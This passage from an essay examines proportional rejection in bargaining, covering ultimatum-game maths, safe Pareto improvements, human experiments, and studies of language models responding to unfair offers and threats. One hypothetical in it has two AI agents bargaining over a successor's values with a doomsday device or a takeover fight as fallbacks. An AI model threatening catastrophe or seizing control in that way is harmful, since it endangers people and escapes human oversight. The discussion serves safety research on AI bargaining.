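| None | 56% | 83% | $3.33 |
| 10% | 51% | 81% | $3.26 |
| 20% | 44% | 79% | $3.17 |
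| 30% | 37% | 76% | $3.05 |
| 50% | 11% | 67% | $2.67 |
| 60% | no probability is low enough | 58% | $2.33 |

If a tenth of the population yields, allowing for them costs a responder who is offered $4 only 7 cents on average. Once more than five-ninths yield, a $9 demand is profitable even if everyone else always refuses it. Up to that point, a fixed threshold of $5 would deter the demand without any adjustment, whereas proportional rejection at the ceiling fails if there are any yielders at all. But the fixed threshold still loses every deal in which the demander was only slightly mistaken.

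The calculation also assumes that the other responders will reject more often to make up for those who yield, but they have little reason to. A responder facing a $9 demand gets $1 by accepting and averages about 51 cents by following the adjusted rule. If demanders know only how the whole population behaves, one responder's rejections hardly affect what demanders ask of it, so each responder does better by yielding. As more responders yield, the rest must reject even more often to compensate.

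A responder whose policy is visible escapes this if demanders check the policy first. A demander in this example has good reason to check, because it can then ask the yielders for $9 and everyone else for $5, averaging $5.40 without risking a rejection. Blind commitment does better only if some responders give in to fixed demands but stand firm against flexible ones. If a tenth of responders behave this way and the rest use proportional rejection, a demander known to adapt gets $5 from everyone, while one committed to $9 still averages about $5.40.

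Samin's advice to respond to the demand and ignore how the demander came to make it is therefore sound for an individual responder. A responder that went easier on demanders who hadn't tried to predict it would give demanders a reason not to try. But following this advice can't change what a demander believed about everyone else when it committed itself.

### Making failure less costly

If some clashes will happen anyway, the parties can try to make them less destructive. Safe Pareto improvements, the changes to bargaining strategies mentioned earlier that leave no party worse off, whatever the original strategies were, are meant to do this. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would. They would have to agree on the odds, though not on who deserves the territory, and agreeing on the odds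 is hard if one of them is bluffing about its strength.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals, the harmless substitutes for real threats that Oesterheld and colleagues tested on language models. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal does not harm the demander, unlike a commitment never to give in, and that nobody has to work out who is in the stronger position before using one.

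DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study another kind, which they call renegotiation. Each party submits a program that can read the other's. A renegotiating program contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
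2. It works out what would happen if both defaults played each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it looks for an outcome that is better for at least one party and worse for neither.
4. If both programs name the same better outcome, it plays its part in that. Otherwise it plays its default against the other's default.

Their example is a meeting with three possible times. The first is worth 3 to one party and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to both. Each party may submit a program that always insists on that party's favourite time, expecting the other to yield. If both do this, they never meet. With renegotiation, they can make the same demands and still end up meeting at the third time.

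Renegotiation suits a demander that has committed itself, because its demand does not have to change. Bob's blind commitment to his favourite time can contain a clause about what to do if Alice turns out to have made one too. This differs from simply backing down because, as *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains, a renegotiating program changes its behaviour only if the other side has demanded no more than it would have demanded from the default program. If Alice asks for more because Bob is willing to renegotiate, she no longer gets the better outcome.

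### How much the improvement guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party does at least as well by its own estimate if it is willing to renegotiate up to a point called the Pareto meet minimum. This point gives each party the lowest payoff it gets in any outcome on the Pareto frontier. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each party. In the earlier game of Chicken, it is −1 for each driver, the payoff from swerving while the other goes straight, compared with −100 in a crash.

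Intuitively, a party that falls back to this point does no better than if it had given the other side everything, so the fallback doesn't reward stubbornness. This also makes the guarantee weak in milder disputes. In the $10 ultimatum game, the worst efficient outcome for either player is to get nothing, which is also what they get if they fail to agree, so the theorem guarantees them no improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be strengthened in general, because some parties will have beliefs that make them unwilling to go beyond the minimum.

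Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, connect the result to the 2013 discussion of fairness. Yudkowsky's lists guarantee the same minimum when everyone uses them, but he did not prove that each agent would want to. Their proof needs three conditions:

- The parties commit independently, without treating their own choice as evidence about the other's.
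- Each can be certain that the other will do what its program says.
- No party believes that the other will bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate.

Clippy's worry returns with the last condition, which DiGiovanni treats as unsettled in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026). An agent that joins can be told that bargaining harder will disqualify it from the fallback, but one that stays out has no fallback to lose and might adopt a rule of pressing harder against anyone who uses such improvements. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the 2024 algorithms is flawed because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which encourages the other side to renegotiate more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but he had not yet confirmed it formally. Unpublished work he mentions suggests that the assumption that both sides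 commit at once may be easier to drop.

The agenda describes two ways to reassure a party like Clippy. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. An agent that would have asked for 50% if it had expected no fallback, but now asks everyone for 60%, meets the first condition and fails the second. The other side gains nothing by staying out, but the agent still demands more because it expects failure to be less bad. Some researchers consider the second condition important, but the agenda leaves open whether it is necessary.

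The parties must also choose the same improvement, and they may have to bargain over which one. One country might accept only a lottery weighted by each side's odds of winning the war, while the other might accept only a fair coin toss. The 2024 result partly solves this for renegotiation by having each side offer a set of fallbacks. Finding an improvement can also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check only afterwards. They show that deciding whether any safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some of the settings they consider.

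DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements in most cases without outside help, but worries that somebody may accidentally rule these improvements out. Developers might, for instance, adopt the prudent-sounding rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war then left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda includes tests for such mistakes, more theory, and a case to put to AI companies. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported first results from tests of models and a benchmark under construction, but said that very limited staff capacity was holding the work back.

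### Combining the two approaches

In an example from the agenda, two AI agents negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, each tries to take over without using a doomsday device.

Now suppose A uses proportional rejection, with 50% as the fair share. Assume each agent's payoff is its percentage share, except that doomsday is worth −100 to each and a takeover fight is worth 0, the same as giving up everything. The table shows what happens when B demands 80%, depending on what follows a refusal.

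| After a refusal | B's payoff | A's payoff | A accepts just under | B averages about | A averages about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday | −100 | −100 | 83% | 50 | 0 |
| Takeover fight, A's policy unchanged | 0 | 0 | 83% | 67 | 17 |
| Takeover fight, A's policy recalculated | 0 | 0 | 63% | 50 | 13 |
| B carries out a harmless threat | −100 | 0 | 83% | 50 | 17 |
| Each gets what the other's demand leaves it | 50 | 20 | never | 50 | 20 |

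Replacing doomsday with a fight helps both agents if A's policy stays the same, but it also makes B's unfair demand profitable. It raises D, B's payoff when A refuses, so the acceptance formula requires A to refuse more often. A then still gains from the change, but B no longer does. The two approaches conflict here because participation independence requires A to treat B as it would have without the fallback, so that B will join, while proportional rejection requires A to be stricter, so that B will not gain by asking for 80%.

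They compete less when the improvement mainly spares the responder. With a harmless threat, A loses nothing and B stands to lose as much as before, so A can keep its policy. B then has no reason to switch to the harmless threat, but A can use its margin to provide one. If A accepts the 80% demand only 80% of the time, B averages 44 under the threat of doomsday. A can let B's loss from the harmless threat fall from 100 to anything above 70 without making the demand worth more than a fair one.

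The last row applies Stuart Armstrong's rule. It gives A the most of any row in which B gains nothing by its demand, and it requires no lottery. A can keep the lottery for a B that refuses to take part. Suppose A accepts the 80% demand 80% of the time if B stays out. If B takes part, A always refuses the demand but allows B a fallback worth 49. B then gets 50 by asking for its fair share, 49 by demanding too much and taking part, and an average of 44 by demanding too much and staying out. When B demands too much, A gets 20 if B takes part and averages −4 if it stays out.

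This arrangement gives B a reason to join even if its demand is already fixed, as long as its program can still accept a fallback. It breaks participation independence, because A refuses B more often if B joins than if B stays out. If B can read A's whole program, it will see that it does better by joining anyway. But if B checks only whether A bargains harder with those who join, it will stay out, and A will be left with the lottery.

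## Do people and AI systems reject demands in this way?

People reject unfair offers even when they will never meet the other player again. In 2004 the economists Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from ultimatum game experiments. On average, demanders offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refuse low offers more often than high ones, as proportional rejection requires. Whether this makes unfair offers unprofitable depends on how often responders refuse each size of offer.

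*Fair farmers, self-interested students*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives these rates for a group of Kenyan farmers and a group of American students. The data come from a 2006 cross-cultural study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues. The table compares the rates with the ceiling for a responder who considers an equal split fair, and shows the demander's average earnings from each offer as a share of the pie.

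| Offer | Ceiling on acceptance | Farmers accept | Demander averages with farmers | Students accept | Demander averages with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| 30% | 71% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
| 10% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither group refuses low offers often enough to remove the gain from offering less than half. The farmers come closer, because only the 40% offer earns the demander more than an equal split. (The textbook's prose gives their acceptance rate for that offer as 89% instead of 96%, but the demander would still average 53%.) About half of the farmers offered exactly 40%. They refuse lower offers far more often than the rule requires. A refusal rate of 29% would be enough to make a 30% offer worse for the demander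 than an equal split, but they refuse it 48% of the time, which reduces the responder's average from about 21% of the pie to 16%. Their behaviour resembles refusing any offer below a fixed threshold between 20% and 40%.

The students are too lenient to deter low offers, since every offer from 10% to 40% earns the proposer more than an equal split. The most profitable offer, 30%, was also the most common. Only 11% of the students offered 40% or more, compared with 60% of the farmers.

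Yet the students' acceptance rates roughly follow the pattern that proportional rejection produces. Apart from the margin, the rule keeps the demander's average return the same whatever it asks for, and student demanders averaged between 52% and 60% for every offer from 10% to 40%. If the students thought that 40% was a fair offer, the rule would have them accept at most 67% of 10% offers, 75% of 20% offers and 86% of 30% offers, and they accepted less than that in each case. The deterrent still failed because they also refused a tenth of the 40% offers, which lowered the average return on a "fair" offer to 54%, so offering 30% paid better.

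These figures describe groups, so they don't show that any individual decides at random. Each student may have a fixed minimum, in which case the demander's risk comes from not knowing which student they will meet. A population could follow the rule exactly without anyone randomising. Half its members would accept any positive offer, a sixth would refuse even 40%, and the rest would have minimums in between. But the deterrent would disappear if demanders learned to tell these people apart, since they could then offer each person the least that person would accept.

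### Shrinking the pie and competing for it

In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or reject the whole offer. In 2003 the economists James Andreoni, Marco Castillo and Ragan Petrie published experiments with a "convex" version, in which the responder can shrink the pie to any size before the two players divide it in the proposed proportions. Some responders shrank it only partway.

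A responder can shrink the total instead of rejecting at random. If offered $4 of $10, the responder can shrink the total to just under $8.33, which leaves the demander slightly less than $5 and the responder about $3.33. Proportional rejection gives the players the same amounts on average, but shrinking gives them these amounts with certainty. The demander can also see the policy in a single round. The method works only for things that can be divided, so it would suit an order for paperclips better than the sale of a car.

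People refuse low offers less often when they compete with another responder, although proportional rejection would require them to refuse more often. CORE Econ reports an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr in which a demander makes the same offer to two responders and needs only one to accept, so the demander has an outside option if either refuses. If an equal split is the fair share, a single responder using proportional rejection would accept a $3 offer less than 71% of the time. Two responders would each have to accept it less than 47% of the time to keep the demander's overall chance of acceptance below 71%. Real responders refused less often when they had a competitor, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the pie to 26%. CORE Econ explains that a refusal no longer reliably punishes the demander, so even people who care about fairness accept low offers.

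### What makes people refuse

A responder who follows the rule refuses to influence what demanders ask for, but people may refuse for a different reason. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models a responder who cares about money, about being ahead of or behind the other player, and about morality. Disliking being behind is called "spite", and morality means giving some weight to what would happen if the other player used the same strategy.

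Leave morality out for a moment, and suppose that a responder loses α units of utility for every dollar by which the demander is ahead. An offer of y dollars out of $10 puts the demander 10 − 2y dollars ahead, so the responder accepts if

y ≥ α(10 − 2y), or y ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α)

Someone with no spite (α = 0) accepts any offer. With α at one-half, the person refuses anything below $2.50. With α at 1, the minimum is about $3.33, and it stays below $5 however large α gets.

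Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that the last point still holds when they add morality. Some spite is necessary and sufficient for refusing a positive offer. Morality cannot cause refusals, but it amplifies them if spite is fairly weak. It also makes people more generous as demanders. Someone who offered less than they would accept would leave with nothing if they met someone exactly like themselves, so a person with strong enough moral concerns offers more than their own minimum.

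They then apply the model to estimates from another team's experimental data. The model predicts that two types of people set positive minimums. One type gives nothing away in the dictator game, where the first player alone decides the split, and the other gives away a substantial share. This fits earlier findings that both selfish and generous people refuse low offers, although the predicted minimums are lower than those in earlier experiments.

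Spite solves one problem for the rule, because a spiteful person wants to refuse $1 in the moment and doesn't need a commitment device or a special decision theory to do it. But spite depends on how unequal an offer is, not how unfair it is. Suppose one business partner did nine-tenths of the work and proposes to keep $9 of every $10, and both partners think this is fair. Under proportional rejection, the other partner always accepts, while the spiteful responder with a minimum of $2.50 always refuses. Spite also gives each person a fixed threshold, so the graded curve in the table could come entirely from differences between people.

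### Whether people agree about the fair share

The farmers and students would waste a lot of money if they played each other. A student who made the students' most common offer of 30% to a farmer would average 36% of the pie instead of 60%. This does not show that Kenyans care more about fairness than Americans, because the difference could come from occupation or local custom as easily as from nationality. Rural Missourians who played the game were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to refuse low offers, and almost every demander among them offered half.

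In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half. CORE Econ suggests that they disliked very unequal outcomes even in their own favour, or did not want the social debt that comes with a large gift. Proportional rejection does not account for these refusals, because its responder accepts any offer at or above its own fair share. One could treat the debt as making the offer worth less to the responder, but a demander from elsewhere would probably not know about the debt.

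People with the same culture and the same information also disagree. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known experiments. Pairs of participants played the plaintiff and defendant in a case based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same evidence. Each privately guessed what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. They then negotiated, and delay cost both money. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $14,500 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were about $17,700 higher.

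Participants had no reason to bluff, because the other side never saw these answers and exaggerating reduced the chance of a bonus. Their roles seem to have affected how they read the evidence. When people learned their roles before reading it, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. In another experiment, asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures from 35% to 4%.

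A gap of this size is a serious problem for proportional rejection, which relies on each side's honest estimate. Suppose that settling saves the two sides $40,000 in total, and that their claims exceed this by $17,700. If they claim equal amounts, each claims $28,850 and would leave the other $11,150. When either side proposes the split it considers fair, the other accepts at most 39% of the time. If settling saves them less than $17,700, at least one side's proposal leaves the other worse off than a trial, judged by what that other side considers fair, and accepting at random won't produce a deal. People who haggle can do better, because they can move towards each other.

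The experiments also suggest a remedy, which is for an agent to estimate the fair share before it learns which side it is on. People can rarely do this in real disputes, but a company could easily give one copy of an AI system the facts of a case without telling it which side it represents, and use that copy's estimate in the negotiation.

### Simulated populations

Random behaviour by responders can make offers more generous even when nobody has an idea of fairness. *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) simulated 1,000 players over 10,000 generations. Each player inherits a typical offer and a typical minimum they will accept. In each game, the actual offer and minimum vary randomly around these values. Players who earn more leave more descendants, who inherit their strategies with small mutations.

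Without the randomness, offers fall to a low level and minimums to nearly zero, as the classical analysis predicts. Adding it raises typical offers considerably, because a demander who offers only slightly more than the usual minimum will sometimes be rejected by a responder with an unusually high one. Responders benefit from the randomness even though their typical minimums stay low.

Responders raise their minimums only when a refusal has a chance of about 80% or more of leading to another game between the same two players, because they can then wait for a better offer. Moderate chances of another game slightly reduce offers instead, because demanders can try a low offer first and try again if it fails. These results fit the earlier arithmetic for second offers. When another game is almost certain, the players become "naysayers" who ask for more than they would offer.

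Ichinose and Sayama assume that everyone's behaviour is equally noisy and that the chance of another game never changes. They don't claim that noise is the main reason for human fairness. Unlike a responder using proportional rejection, their responders can refuse fair offers, because the minimums they accept vary randomly.

A newer model produces fair offers through repetition. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026), demanders and responders choose in each round between half the pie and a share close to zero, based on the other side's last move. In a single round, only the unfair outcome is stable. In repeated games, fair strategies can resist a small number of unfair newcomers. In short games, this works when both sides copy the other's last move. In games beyond a critical length, it works when demanders copy and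 responders insist on half every time. The second arrangement is the one proportional rejection is meant to produce, in which the responder stands firm and the demander adapts. However, the model assumes it can arise only through many rounds with the same partner, and it gives responders a fixed demand instead of a graded response.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

No published experiment appears to have tested proportional rejection in an AI agent, but researchers have studied several of the things it depends on, including whether separately trained agents agree about fairness.

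In the 2021 experiments by Stastny and colleagues, the researchers gave some programs a fairness criterion. Others had no explicit criterion and used a learning method that takes account of how the other player will learn. These programs settled on different outcomes in different training runs of the Bach and Stravinsky game, and programs from separate runs failed to coordinate when paired. Developers can therefore produce agents that disagree about fairness without giving them any view of it.

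Scores could be much lower when the two players followed different criteria. In a game where two players collect coins on a grid, one program that maximised the total payoff scored 0.82 out of 1 with a partner that did the same. It scored 0.12 with a partner that also penalised inequality, and 0.69 with a partner that would follow either criterion.

Stastny and colleagues also prove that when two such agents follow different fairness criteria, each of which would lead to a stable agreement if both followed it, neither agent can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two agreements. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, where the agreements are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), the agents can get at most (2, 1). Stuart Armstrong's rule would reach this limit. To do better against a wider range of partners, an agent must give up the stability of its policy, which makes it exploitable.

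### Language models in the ultimatum game

More recent studies use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four families of models with human players. As responders, GPT, Llama and Qwen would accept less money than people would, but DeepSeek would not. The American students rejected low offers so rarely that making them was still profitable, so a model even more lenient than people like them would be easy to exploit. However, these models are well over a year old, and the four families differed in most of the games.

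Most studies of this kind can't show whether a model follows proportional rejection, because of how they summarise its answers. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an otherwise suitable experiment. The researchers ran the game with pies of 2 to 10 units and repeated each set-up 100 times, enough to estimate roughly how often a model accepts each offer. They then reduced the answers to a switching point, the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time, and used this to estimate its aversion to being behind.

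A model that followed proportional rejection perfectly would look completely selfish on this measure. If it considers an equal split fair, it accepts an offer of $1 out of $10 about 55% of the time and accepts better offers more often. Its switching point is therefore the lowest positive offer, the same as for a model that accepts everything, even though only proportional rejection deters unfair offers.

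Models' decisions can also depend on things that should make no difference to the rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards different emotions and presented them with every unfair whole-dollar offer for pots of various sizes. Most models refused more often when steered towards sadness or disgust, as people do when they feel those emotions. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from descriptions of ultimatum game experiments in their training data. A demander who could change a model's mood might then change how often it accepts without improving the offer.

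Models can become less likely to refuse low offers when a game is repeated. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language models simulated 300 pairs of people playing ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. Refusals rose to 19.0% in the seventh round, then dropped to about 2%. If the pie was 100 units and an equal split was fair, the rule would call for refusing an offer of 26.9 almost a third of the time. The paper describes the pattern as consistent with human behaviour in repeated games. The pattern is bad for a responder that wants to deter unfair offers, because offers fell and responders eventually accepted nearly all of them.

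People do not seem to mind if an AI system refuses on their behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged a refusal by a language model acting for someone to be no less appropriate than a refusal by a person. They also thought it was as appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model as the same offer from a person. A company whose agent turned down unfair offers would therefore not necessarily look worse than one whose staff did, although participants judged single refusals and not a published lottery.

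### AI demanders

Proportional rejection works best against a demander that calculates how likely each demand is to succeed. Some AI negotiators now make this calculation explicitly. The agent in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) uses one statistical model to estimate the chance that an offer will be accepted (p in the acceptance formula) and another to estimate its own payoff after a rejection (D). It then compares splits between 35% and 60% and a fallback offer, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

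Two of its safeguards affect how a responder should behave. The agent uses the fitted model only if it has enough data and the data show that asking for more makes acceptance less likely. A responder whose past dealings were all fair has never had to refuse anything, so this agent could not learn from its record to expect refusals. The agent also departs from its fallback offer only if it estimates an improvement of more than 0.015. If this is a share of the pie, it comes to 15 cents in $10. With Yudkowsky's exponent, a $6 demand earns less than a cent less on average than a fair one, so an agent whose fallback was to demand $6 would not switch to the fair demand. To make it switch, the responder would have to accept the $6 demand less than 81% of the time, instead of just under 83%.

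Developers may also train negotiators against partners that never punish unfairness. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests negotiating agents against a simulated partner that accepts each offer with a probability that depends on the offer. The partner walks away only when the latest offer would leave it worse off than no deal. An agent that insists on an unfair price above that threshold can still run out of rounds, but it will never make the partner leave. A model that learned to bargain mainly in such settings might have little reason to expect others to reject offers as unfair.

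### AI systems facing threats

The 2026 study of surrogate goals by Oesterheld and colleagues comes closest to testing the rule with threats. They asked the models 20 times how they would respond to each threat and recorded how often they gave in. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced directory listing or it will spread damaging rumours. The text states the price of the listing and what spreading the rumours would cost the company. If these were $300 and $100, and the company would otherwise have left the owner alone, the rule would allow a model to give in at most 25% of the time, or 5 times in 20.

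The researchers did not make this comparison or test whether the models gave in rarely enough to make threats unprofitable. The models' untrained responses were not encouraging, because some models never gave in during early trials. Never giving in is a safe deterrent, but it is stricter than the rule whenever carrying out a threat would hurt whoever made it. The researchers rewrote the prompt to get more varied answers.

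Other models gave in to threats that could not hurt them. Each scenario had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, and in early trials even strong models often gave in to these as much as to the real threats. The acceptance formula does not rule out this mistake, because it only sets a ceiling, which is the same for pizzas as for rumours. A responder that loses nothing by refusing should still always refuse. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are so rare in training data that models assume any threat must matter to somebody. They had to add instructions to prevent this. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old, so current models may do better.

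One of their training methods could be adapted to proportional rejection. They wanted a model to give in at a particular rate, but OpenAI's training service accepted only complete example answers, not target probabilities. So they collected many answers and discarded some until the proportions were right. To teach a rate of 20%, for example, they could keep two answers that gave in for every eight that refused. The models learned this much better when the examples included reasoning rather than only the final decision.

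Checking an agent's rate after training takes more data than the training itself. If the true rate is 25%, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes nearly 1,900 answers, and even one point is larger than the margin that Yudkowsky's exponent provides in the ultimatum game.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is preparing related tests of whether models keep safe Pareto improvements available. Its agenda lists several ways a model may fail. It may recommend an irreversible commitment that rules out such improvements, even at a user's request, or fail to suggest an improvement that would clearly help. It may also misunderstand what the improvements are, make clear mistakes about the other side's incentives, or be too confident about questions that experts still dispute. The Center plans to move from testing conversations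 to testing negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. It reports, from what it describes as anecdotal evidence, that models available in April 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to run these tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The tests would not show whether an agent's refusals deter unfair demands. An agent could use proportional rejection correctly and still fail them if it committed to the lottery in a way that prevented it from later accepting a less destructive fallback.

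A direct test of proportional rejection would pair the agent with learning demanders, vary their possible gains and losses, and measure whether unfair demands end up earning them less than fair ones. A few lines of ordinary code can calculate the ceiling and draw a random number for the lottery, but the language model would have to supply the fair share and the demander's payoffs, often from claims by a demander with a reason to mislead it.
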